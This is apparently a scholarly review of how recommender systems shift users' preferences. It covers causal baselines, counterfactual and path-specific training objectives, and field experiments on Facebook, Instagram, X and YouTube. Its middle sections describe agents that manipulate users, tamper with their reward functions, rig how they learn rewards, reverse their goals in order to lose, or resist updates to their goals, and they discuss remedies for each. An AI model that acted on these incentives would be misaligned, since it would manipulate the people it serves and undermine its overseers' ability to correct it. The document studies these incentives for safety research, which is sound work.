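In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) replied to Carroll and colleagues. They found the reasoning promising but wrote that "the execution is lacking". They object that users welcome some of the shifts a recommender causes, and that no causal baseline can pick these out. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. If a cookery feed changed his mind, his preferences would move away from what they would have been under a random feed, and the penalty would count that against the cookery feed.

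Carroll and colleagues concede that their safe shifts are incomplete and would penalise some harmless systems. That is tolerable if the penalty only triggers an investigation, but less so if it is used in training, where nobody asks the person about the change. Ashton and Franklin suggest telling users what effect a recommendation is likely to have and asking for their consent, as film ratings warn viewers. They admit that a recommender could then try to change what people are willing to consent to.

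### Built-in attractors and assumed choices

The researchers built the 270-degree attractor into the simulation. They say they chose the set-up so that a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not all real settings will have this property. The experiment shows that the penalty can restrain such a system, but it is not evidence that real feeds contain profitable tastes of this kind. Curmei and colleagues cite audits of real platforms that did not find the strong polarisation that theoretical models predict. Experiments that change real people's feeds give more direct evidence about what real feeds do.

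The assumed choice rule is harder to do without. Carroll and colleagues argue that an assumption like this is close to necessary, since otherwise nothing connects clicks with preferences. When they tested one incorrect version of the rule, the estimates stayed fairly accurate but got worse as the rule became more wrong. The alternative they mention is to predict only behaviour, without estimating preferences.

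Real users may break the choice rule in a way the test did not cover. In an online experiment, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found strong evidence that people adapt their behaviour when they think it will get them better recommendations later. Maya might skip a political clip she would enjoy because she doesn't want a week of them. Under the choice rule, this would count as a lack of interest, so the rule could be wrong about which clip she likes even if it is right about which one she wants in her feed.

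The rule also treats a preference as whatever drives the next click, a limit that Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people hold several layers of preference, from momentary wants to long-term commitments and values. Maya could keep clicking celebrity clips all year while growing more determined to spend less time on them, and the method would record no change.

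### Tests on real users

No one seems to have published a test of the 2022 method on real people. *SimUSER* (2025) ran a related test on fifty simulated users run by language models. When the recommender showed them only action and horror films, they came to rate those genres higher, especially after more than twenty pages. This is consistent with the mere-exposure effect, but language models learn from text written by people who know about such effects, so the result is weak evidence of how real viewers would respond.

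Zielnicki and colleagues, most of whom worked at Netflix, did the nearest study of real users. They fitted a choice model to 35 days of viewing by about two million subscribers. The model uses small random variations that Netflix already adds to its recommendations to separate a viewer's own taste for a title from the boost the title gets by being recommended. They estimated that random recommendations would cut the chance of a subscriber watching anything on a given day by 16%, and that showing everyone the most popular titles would cut it by 12%.

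They checked the model against an experiment, which Carroll and colleagues could not do. For five weeks, Netflix made some categories more prominent and others less so for eight groups of about a million users each. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead correlated at 0.86 with what they did watch. This is good evidence that the model handles ordinary changes in ranking. But the experiment changed prominence only about as much as Netflix's routine tests do, and a fully random page would be a far bigger change.

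Zielnicki and colleagues note that the 16% is probably too low. The boost in their model reflects viewers' trust in the current recommender, and viewers would trust a random one less. The same problem would affect any estimate of the random-feed baseline from logs, because people's responses to items that a good recommender chose are a poor guide to how they would respond to items chosen at random.

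If the study's estimate of 16% less viewing with a random feed is even roughly right, people would spend some of their viewing hours on something else, such as another app or a friend. Carroll and colleagues' simulation leaves out any effect of those hours on people's tastes, because its users never stop watching. The Netflix model measures what people watch, not what they have come to want, so it gives no estimate of an induced shift in preferences.

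*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) explains that better evidence is scarce because platform policies and short observation windows limit studies of real users, while simulations depend on their assumptions. A platform could still run part of the test by giving a randomly chosen group a random feed for some months and comparing their choices with the method's forecast. It would have to keep that group's clicks out of its ordinary recommender, which could otherwise learn from them and carry the effects past the end of the test. In a field experiment described in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a platform ran a temporary campaign for a social cause, and its recommender learned from how users responded. The platform became more engaging and stayed so after the campaign ended.

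## Training an agent on preferences it could not have affected

Carroll and colleagues' penalty lowers a recommender's score when its users' preferences move away from a baseline, which gives it a reason to keep them there. Designers can also use a baseline to score the system by the preferences a person would have had under some fixed reference policy, however her actual preferences have changed since. The system then gains nothing by changing her preferences or by keeping them the same. One of the objectives Carroll and colleagues compared in 2024 works this way, and other researchers had already proposed several versions.

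### Two routes from a post to a click

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with causal influence diagrams. Each diagram has nodes for the agent's decision, its reward, and the parts of the world in between, with arrows showing what affects what. For a recommender, one arrow runs directly from the posts it shows to the user's clicks, because people click on posts that suit them. Another route runs from the posts to the clicks through the user's opinions. A recommender can therefore get more clicks either by finding posts that suit the user or by changing the user's opinions.

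When an agent can raise its reward by influencing some variable, such as the user's opinions, it has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive over that variable. They prove that a causal diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the reward. The absence of a path therefore rules out the incentive, but a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists, because the effect along it may be zero.

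Their remedy removes the last arrow of the longer route by rewarding the recommender for the number of clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Posts still change her opinions, but the changed opinions no longer affect the reward. The direct route remains, so the recommender is still rewarded for showing her things she likes.

Suppose a feed can show Maya series A or series B for a week. If her tastes stayed the same, she would click on A 5 times and on B 3 times. But watching B changes her tastes, which leads to 6 more clicks on B, for a total of 9. A recommender rewarded for every click would show her B, while one rewarded only for the clicks she would have made with unchanged tastes would show her A.

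Now add series C, which an undisturbed Maya would click on 6 times and which also changes her.

| Series | Clicks with undisturbed tastes | Clicks she actually makes | Does it change her tastes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | No |
| B | 3 | 9 | Yes |
| C | 6 | 8 | Yes |

The redesigned recommender picks C, and Maya's tastes still change. Cutting the route only removes the recommender's incentive to change them, so it would pick C even if C changed them far more than B does. An impact penalty instead lowers an option's score for changing her tastes. If the penalty for any change were 5 points, A would win with 5, against 4 for B and 3 for C.

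Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out side effects. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) adds the term "impact incentive" for cases where an agent will predictably affect something, whether or not it gains from it. C gives the redesigned recommender an impact incentive over Maya's tastes but no instrumental control incentive.

The cut can still prevent much harm. Koen Holtman gives an example in a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). A site lines up five posts for a user, who leaves the first time she doesn't click on one. She clicks on a cat post half the time. She clicks on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but after reading it she clicks on every panda post that follows. Five panda posts therefore get 2 clicks on average, while five cat posts get just under 1. With the cut,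 the recommender judges the panda posts by her original tastes, which would give them only about 0.66 clicks, so it shows her the cat posts instead.

### Rewards from a world that did not happen

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) covers a related problem with an agent's own reward function. This function is the rule, usually a program, that scores what happens. People may correct it while the agent is running, and the agent can sometimes score more by interfering with the correction.

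In one of their gridworlds, a user wants the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area and keep rocks out. The reward function mistakenly rewards rocks instead until the agent visits the user's square, which corrects it. Two other squares switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

Everitt and colleagues instead propose a counterfactual reward function. The agent maximises the reward function that would have been in force if it had followed a fixed policy, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, which the designers choose for its small influence and do not optimise. In the gridworld, an agent following $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ walks to the user and stays there. The trained agent predicts that the user would then have rewarded diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Switching the squares would change the actual reward function but not the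 one the agent is maximising.

We can apply this to Maya by replacing the reward function with her tastes and $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ with, say, a random feed. But the proof assumes that the reward function is "private", meaning that it doesn't directly affect the rest of the world. That may be nearly true of a program inside an agent, but it isn't true of Maya's tastes, which affect how often she opens the app, whom she meets and what she passes on to her friends. A feed that earns points according to her undisturbed tastes could still gain by changing her actual ones, if the change made her open the app more often and so gave the feed more chances to earn points.

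The method also has two drawbacks, which Everitt and colleagues (2019) acknowledge. The agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. Suppose the feed leads Maya to a council meeting, and she then asks for more clips about local politics. With a random feed she would not have gone, so the system has no reason to count her request. The agent also keeps an incentive to learn the counterfactual reward function. That is usually helpful, but Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn it.

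### Rigging the answer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) asked in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* when an agent is learning what somebody wants and when it is influencing the answer. In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises. Banking is worth 10 points and medicine 1, and the child treats the first answer from either parent as final.

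A learning process is riggable if the agent can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. It is unriggable if the following sum is the same for every policy $\pi$:

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

Here $h_m$ is what has happened so far, $h_n$ is a complete history, and $\xi$ is the agent's initial belief about what kind of world it is in. The term $e_\rho(h_n)$ is the average reward function that the learning process $\rho$ gives after that history. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable.

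An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition:

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

For each possible world $\mu$, the rule $\eta$ fixes the probabilities of the reward functions $R$ in advance. The agent's actions can reveal which world it is in, but can't change the probabilities for that world. This condition holds if the child knows that the parents agree but doesn't know what they will say.

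A process can be unriggable but still influenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent it asks. But when the parents would give different answers, the child's choice of whom to ask determines its career.

Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show that this gap matters. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse this goal so that it wants the other side to win. Whatever it does, it has an even chance of wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. Yet the agent does best by reversing its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

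Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The main theorem gives a partial converse, that if the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable equivalent with the same average reward functions and therefore the same best behaviour. But the equivalent process may have odd goals. For the two independent parents, one such process assigns one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's to a world in which both say "banker". So a formally uninfluenceable process may still not give the agent a sensible target.

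### Which parent is right?

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If an agent must maximise the reward that somebody will write and put in an envelope an hour from now, it can write that reward itself. If it must instead maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope "if we had not turned you on", it learns nothing about that reward by writing its own. In general, the designer picks a default policy, and the agent maximises the reward function that the learning process would have produced under that policy.

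They tested this in a gridworld version of the career example. The agent starts next to the money and the stethoscope, with the father one square away and the mother two squares away in the other direction. Each step costs 0.1. The default policy is to go to the mother.

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking. Without an answer, it treats both careers as equally likely, so it values going straight for the money at 4.9. Judged by the parents' actual advice, that choice scores −0.1. The counterfactual agent already knows what the mother would say, so it goes straight to the stethoscope and scores 0.9.

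When the parents' answers are independent, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. It expects a score of 5.2, but its true average is 2.45. The counterfactual agent asks the mother and gets 5.0. These "true" scores are based on the mother's answer because the default policy goes to her. If the default had been to ask the father, the standard agent's true score would have been 5.2. The experiment shows that the counterfactual agent sticks to the reference it was given, but not that the reference was a good one.

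### Delicate states

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) brought proposals of this kind into one framework in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is both subtle (hard to specify a reward for) and manipulable (easy to harm through deliberate action). A person's political beliefs may be both. It would be hard, and perhaps unethical, to write down which beliefs a recommender should promote.

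Their path-specific objective gives the agent credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. In their notation, the agent maximises

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}$$

This is the total reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards, while the delicate state $\mathbf{Z}$ develops as it would have after a default action $\bar a$. The "natural distribution" is the probability distribution of $\mathbf{Z}$ after that default action.

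This calculation uses the undisturbed state everywhere, unlike the 2019 method. If Maya's tastes are the delicate state, the feed's predicted reward depends on how often she would open the app with her undisturbed tastes. Changing her tastes to make her a heavier user therefore no longer raises the predicted reward.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 point and the short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push him into the river. A standard agent pushes him and collects 10. Under the path-specific objective, the person's position is delicate, so the agent calculates as though he would still be on the path after a push, and therefore takes the long path.

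If he ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, even if it pushed him in by accident, which can happen in a version where one action in ten is random. An agent should usually adapt to changed circumstances like this. But when the changed circumstances are a person's preferences, adapting makes earlier influence part of the new starting point, as it does under a stepwise baseline. Suppose series C happens to change Maya's tastes the way B would have. A week later she would click on B 9 times without any further change, so the feed can show her B.

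The safety of this method depends on a third condition, stability. A delicate state is stable if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare it to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already meet influences from many directions. But they also say stability could fail if the content that most interests someone with her present views would also radicalise her, as Series C would.

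### The recommender experiment

They tested the objective on a simulation from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article, and users become more interested in whatever the recommender shows them. Users who click also become more loyal, meaning they visit more often. Recommenders that learn only from the next click are not directly rewarded for shaping users, but every ten steps the program replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. This selection favours recommenders whose users have become easier to predict.

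Farquhar and colleagues changed the score used for selection so that it no longer rewarded changes in users' preferences. They tried three estimates of what those preferences would otherwise have been: the initial preferences, the preferences produced by a rule that makes each user's favourite topic slightly more popular at every step, and the preferences users would have under a uniformly random recommender. All three reduced preference drift by similar amounts, the random recommender slightly more than the others. Accuracy hardly fell, and training took less than 15% longer.

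None of them stopped the drift in this simulation. Even a random recommender caused some drift, and accurate recommenders caused more because they kept showing people the same favourite topics. In another method, from Krueger and colleagues, the recommenders swap users with one another. This seemed to work at first because it slowed learning, but it later improved accuracy and so led to more drift.

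Users' loyalty changed as much as before because Farquhar and colleagues had not classed it as delicate. They assumed that a recommender may properly build loyalty by giving good service. That is plausible for a newspaper, but much less so for a companion chatbot whose users come to depend on it. They acknowledge that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical question. The agent keeps its full incentive to control anything the designer does not class as delicate.

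### Cases the data do not contain

Calculating a path-specific reward requires knowing how people would behave in circumstances that never occur. Suppose Maya watches series B. The feed has to predict what she would click if she had experienced everything else that followed from watching B but kept the tastes she would have had without seeing it. No group in a trial is in that position. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single time step. Simulations can, but only with further assumptions.

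Armstrong and Gorman show how this gap can make the method fail. In their example, a mobile game pairs a new player with a stronger opponent who has an expensive mace. The player loses, overrates the mace and buys one, although a cheap longsword is just as good. To prevent this, the designers score the pairing by what the player would buy if she still ranked the weapons as she did at the start.

But watching the opponent also teaches her how to use a mace. In the data, players who faced the mace overrate it and know how to use it, while players who faced the longsword do neither. If the system's model attributes the purchases to the ranking, it predicts that a player with her original ranking would buy the longsword, so the system gains nothing from the trick. If the model attributes them to the knowledge, it predicts that she would still buy the mace, so the system keeps using the trick.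 Both models fit the data equally well. With a great deal of data, the system might find a few players who know how to use a mace but never overrated it. These players may be unusual, such as an artist who buys the mace for its looks, and the system would then base its predictions for everyone on them.

In a reply to Armstrong and Gorman, the researchers who had proposed the cut agreed that a system without a control incentive can still influence people as a side effect. They had added the word "instrumental" to the term to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem was worse, because such a system can learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating people on purpose.

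Using a model of the original user may also fail to remove the agent's incentive to change preferences. According to *Discovering Agents* (2022), that depends on how the designers obtained the model. Designers commonly train such models on past clicks, so the predictions reflect how people react to recommendations, including any changes the recommendations cause. Everitt and colleagues (2021) suggest training the model to predict clicks on each post as if it were the only one shown. Holtman points out that learning from one post per user would severely limit the training data, and that pooling many users' clicks makes it hard to separate original opinions from influenced ones.

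### Choosing the reference policy

Each method needs a reference and a way to predict what the person would be like under it.

| Proposal | Reference | When the two courses of events part | How the designers know the undisturbed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues (2019) | A fixed policy with little influence, such as going to the user and staying there | At the agent's first action | The agent has learned how the user makes corrections |
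| Armstrong and colleagues | Any default policy, such as going to the mother | At the agent's first action | The agent knows the probabilities of the possible worlds |
| Everitt and colleagues (2021) | The user before the posts influenced her | Before the posts | A separately trained model predicts her clicks |
| Farquhar and colleagues | A policy the designers trust, such as a random recommender | At the current decision | A simulation, a rule for how tastes drift, or the tastes on record |

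The proofs hold for any reference. A feed that serves the tastes Maya would have had with a rival app has no more incentive to manipulate her than one that serves the tastes she would have had with her friends' suggestions. So a designer could choose a very bad reference and still prove that the incentive was gone.

Removing the agent's incentive to change a person's preferences is easier than serving her well. Removing the incentive only requires a reference the agent cannot control, and Farquhar and colleagues note that even an inaccurate estimate can meet this condition. Serving her well requires an accurate estimate and a reference whose results she would want. Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, which is hard when the person is still growing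 up.

Some later work avoids modelling an undisturbed person. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains an agent on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval of each action. The paper proves that the agent has a control incentive over the state and rewards at the current step but not at later steps, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive at every step. In Maya's feed, this would remove the incentive to cultivate a taste now and gain clicks from it next month. It wouldn't help if series B changed her tastes and collected its 9 clicks within a single step. The overseer would also have to judge which changes in her are welcome, and the agent has a control incentive over the overseer's approval.

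*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also uses a counterfactual reward, but to stop an AI from resisting changes to its own goals. The AI can reject an update without penalty, and its reward for any action is what it would have expected if it had rejected updates, whether or not it did. Accepting an update therefore doesn't lower its reward, and a small bonus can make accepting strictly better. This baseline is easy to specify because the designers built in the choice between accepting and rejecting. A person can't reject a feed's influence in the same way, because even if she stops using the app, her tastes will already reflect the time she spent on it.

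## Experiments that switch off a social media feed or its ranking

Designers who train an agent on undisturbed preferences have to predict what those preferences would be. Experimenters can instead take something away from a randomly chosen group of people and observe what happens to their preferences. On social media, they have removed the whole platform, the ranking of posts, reshared posts or hostile posts. Each removal leaves people with something different to read, so each experiment tests a different baseline.

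### Leaving the platform

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, removed the most, since they had people leave the platform entirely. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27% got $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the US presidential election. The comparison group got $25 to deactivate for only the first week, so the experiment compares five weeks without the platform with five weeks of ordinary use.

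One outcome was affective polarisation, the gap between how favourably people see their own party and how favourably they see the other. Leaving Facebook lowered it by 0.031 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people differ from one another. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from a fall of 0.062 SD to no change. The estimate for Instagram was nearly the same. Allcott and colleagues counted neither result as significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. They also ruled out effects larger than 0.04 SD on issue polarisation, which concerns people's opinions on eight policy questions.

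Leaving Facebook may have shifted votes toward Biden. On a scale where a vote for Trump counts as 1, a vote for Biden as −1 and anything else as 0, it lowered the average by 0.026 (interval 0.005 to 0.046). This is equivalent to 1.3% of participants switching from Trump to Biden. The effect narrowly missed the researchers' preset threshold for significance.

These effects are small, but five weeks is a short time. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978. If the estimated effect of 0.031 SD is right, five weeks away from Facebook reversed about eighteen months of that growth. The data are also consistent with an effect close to zero.

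*The welfare effects of social media* (2020) reports an earlier, smaller experiment by Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues. They randomised 2,897 Facebook users and paid some of them to stay off it for a month before the 2018 midterm elections. Issue polarisation fell by a significant 0.10 SD and affective polarisation by a non-significant 0.06 SD. Allcott and colleagues suggest two reasons why the later experiment found smaller effects: the issues were different, and in a presidential election people hear about politics from many other sources anyway. If the second reason is right, removing Facebook produced a different baseline in 2018 than in 2020, because people's other exposure to politics differed.

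Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, those who left Facebook spent about 2 more minutes a day on Instagram, 8 more on other social apps and 1 more on news apps. Together these replaced about a quarter of the 43 minutes a day that comparison users spent on Facebook's app. Those who left Instagram moved more than half of their Instagram time to other apps, nearly all of it to other social media. They largely used YouTube, Twitter or Snapchat instead, so the small effects of leaving may partly be because the apps are so alike, as with Maya's feed and its rival.

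People who left Facebook did not make up for the news they had seen there, and they scored 0.098 SD lower on a test of recent events. They may have become slightly better at spotting false stories, but that result was not statistically significant.

The participants were an unusual group. Meta, which owns both platforms, invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and about one in 530 ended up in the main sample. All of them were willing to give up the app for the money on offer, so the results provide little evidence about people who would not.

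### Putting the newest posts first

A chronological feed removes the ranking but keeps the platform. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a chronological feed to a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users for three months around the 2020 election, while the comparison group kept the default ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

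People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in issue polarisation, affective polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. The samples were large enough to detect an effect on affective polarisation of about 0.03 SD, which is about the estimated effect of leaving Facebook altogether, so any effect was probably smaller than that.

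Removing the ranking also changed several things that may have opposite effects. An increase in untrustworthy content might make people more hostile to the other party, and a drop in uncivil content might make them less so. An experiment that changes only one thing can separate these effects. *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News but Do Not Detectably Affect Beliefs or Opinions*, from the same project, describes an experiment that removed only reshared posts for three months. This reduced the political news in people's feeds but did not detectably change their beliefs or opinions. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), participants on X, formerly Twitter, installed a browser extension that moved posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes down the feed for one group and up the feed for another.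 Each group had a comparison group that kept the original feed. The reranking lasted seven days, after three days without any change. Affective polarisation changed within the week, although three months without any ranking had not detectably changed it on Facebook. The two platforms are very different, but the contrast suggests that removing the whole ranking at once can hide the effect of one part.

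A chronological feed is not neutral either, because it favours accounts that post often. Suppose Maya follows forty friends who each post once a day and one newspaper that posts forty times a day. Half of her chronological feed will come from the newspaper, even if she has little interest in it. Something like this may happen on X. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) recorded the first 100 posts that participants would see in each kind of feed. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11.3% of those in the ranked ones. These figures are consistent both with saying that the ranking hides news and with saying that the chronological order overloads people with it.

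### When the comparison feed changes

Facebook's comparison group received an unusual ranked feed. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The 2023 paper did not report these changes.

Guess and colleagues found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, a period that covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If Meta's changes to its ranking lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% on those days only, and did not affect the chronological feed,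 the gap between the two feeds would have been about 32% without the changes.

This figure is rough, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and nobody outside Meta knows exactly when most of the changes took effect. It suggests that Facebook's usual ranking also reduced such content, but by less than the experiment implied.

The 2023 paper included a caveat that comparing the chronological feed with another ranking system might give different results. That caveat answers part of the criticism, since any such experiment tests the ranking in use at the time. Bagchi and colleagues reply that the ranking changed during the study, so the comparison group did not get one consistent feed. They add that a company could change its ranking to look better when it knows researchers are watching.

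The experiment may instead have missed an effect of the ordinary feed on attitudes. If Meta had made its ranking milder than usual, the experiment compared two fairly mild feeds.

### Switching the ranking on and switching it off

Both the Facebook and the Instagram experiments took the ranking away from people who already had it. Gauthier and colleagues also switched it on for people who had not been using it. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed and a ranked one. The ranked feed was the default and included posts from accounts they did not follow. The researchers recruited active American users and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the study and 3,759 the ranked one.

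This gives two experiments. The first takes people who started with the chronological feed and compares those who switched to the ranking with those who stayed. The second takes people who started with the ranking and compares those who lost it with those who kept it. The table shows the differences in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets in the middle column. Each P value in the last column is the probability of a difference at least that large if switching had no effect.

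| Outcome | Switching the ranking on | Switching the ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 (P = 0.23) |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 (P = 0.40) |
| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 (P = 0.45) |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 (P = 0.61) |
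| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 (P = 0.86) |

Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the ranking on moved the index 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching the ranking off moved the index by 0.017 SD (P = 0.45). Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarisation or party allegiance.

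If switching off reversed the effect of switching on, the index should have fallen by about 0.12. The reported P value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06, so the data are hard to reconcile with a full or nearly full reversal.

A possible explanation is that the ranking changed which accounts people followed. X's ranking gave more space to conservative posts and to political activists. People who moved to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. By the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher (interval 2.6 to 15.5) than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. If X had then removed the ranking, much of the content it had introduced would have stayed in their feeds.

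A simple model shows what this does to a baseline. Suppose the ranking changes someone's views in two ways. One effect, $D$, lasts only while she sees the ranked feed. The other, $F$, comes from the accounts it leads her to follow, and lasts as long as she follows them. Then

$$\text{switching on} = D + F, \qquad \text{switching off} = -D$$

On X, $D + F$ was about 0.12 SD and $D$ was close to zero, so nearly all of the effect would be in $F$. An experimenter who only switched the ranking off would measure $D$ and might conclude that the ranking had no influence.

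The result would be the same in Maya's case. Suppose she scores 70 with the ranked feed, partly because it led her to follow twenty political accounts, and would have scored 45 with her friends' suggestions. The company then gives her a chronological feed, which is full of posts from those accounts, and seven weeks later she scores 68. A trial comparing her with people who kept the ranking would estimate the ranking's effect at 2 points, although it had been 25.

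Besides accounts, a ranked feed may leave someone with new knowledge, groups, friends or habits, which remain when the ranking is switched off. Removing a system returns people to where they would have been without it only if its effects don't last, a condition Holland calls causal transience. Otherwise, a switch-off trial misses the system's earlier effects, as does any baseline that starts today.

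The model assumes that both groups of users respond to the ranking in the same way, but they may not. People on the chronological feed had chosen it, and on average they were older, better educated and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and still found the asymmetry, but they acknowledge that people who like to be in control might both choose a chronological feed and react more strongly to a ranked one. Switching the ranking on and then off again for the same people new to it would better test whether the effect lasts, but the study did not do this.

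### What this means for the earlier experiments

Gauthier and colleagues argue that lasting effects of the ranking may explain why switching Facebook users to a chronological feed changed no attitudes. By 2020 most users had spent years with the ranking, and three months without it left their friends, groups and pages in place. That is possible, but the Facebook data would look the same if the ranking had never affected anyone's politics. X may also be a special case, since its ranking favoured one side and people use it for politics.

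The model also predicts that leaving a platform has larger effects than losing only the ranking, because leaving removes the followed accounts as well. The 2018 experiment fits this prediction, and so does the possible change in votes in 2020. The near-zero effects on polarisation in 2020 fit it less well.

A holdout group avoids some of these difficulties. This is a random group of users whom a company keeps on an older or simpler version of its product for comparison. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a group that included nearly two million daily active accounts on the chronological feed. *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2022) compared how far politicians' posts reached in this group and in a group with the ranked feed. In six of the seven countries studied, the ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the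 mainstream left.

Twitter's group had advantages as a baseline because it went without the ranking for years and its members did not have to volunteer for a study. Comparing it with other users also shows the effect of introducing a ranking, which is closer to what people mean by "without the algorithm" than the effect of removing one later. But the researchers measured which posts reached people, not what people thought after reading them. Outsiders can't set up such a group, and a company can't create one after the ranking has launched.

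### Replacing the viewer on YouTube

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tested YouTube's recommender with bots in place of human viewers in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They picked the histories of 125 viewers, many of them heavy viewers of far-right videos, from records of what a large panel of Americans watched on their computers.

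For each viewer, four automated accounts, or bots, first watched the same 60 videos as the person, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three each followed recommendations by a fixed rule. One always chose the top video in the sidebar, one chose a random video from the sidebar, and one chose a random video from the homepage.

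The bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real viewers. After adjusting for viewing history, the gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video (interval 0.027 to 0.032), 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for the homepage. The standard deviation of videos' scores is 0.08, so the gaps were between a fifth and three-fifths of a standard deviation. They were larger for people who watched more far-right videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewers' own preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that recommendations, if anything, moderate it.

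The comparison doesn't fully support the first half of that conclusion. The real viewers also saw recommendations and probably chose some of the 60 videos from them, so their histories don't show what they would have watched without a recommender. The experiment shows that passively following YouTube's recommendations leads to milder videos than choosing for oneself from those recommendations and other sources. It can't show how the viewers came to want what they chose, because whatever influenced them had already shaped their histories, and a bot has no tastes for a video to change.

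A second experiment tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a viewer's habits change. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a moderate viewer's. Far-right videos had almost vanished from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate ones, though a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history made the homepage slower to adapt. So YouTube's recommendations mostly return to what they would have been without the far-right history, whereas on X people kept seeing similar posts from the accounts they had followed.

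The bots did several months of viewing in two or three days, and YouTube may treat that pace differently from a normal one. YouTube had also changed its recommender in 2019 to show less borderline content, and nobody can rebuild the earlier version to test it.

### Everyone else keeps their feed

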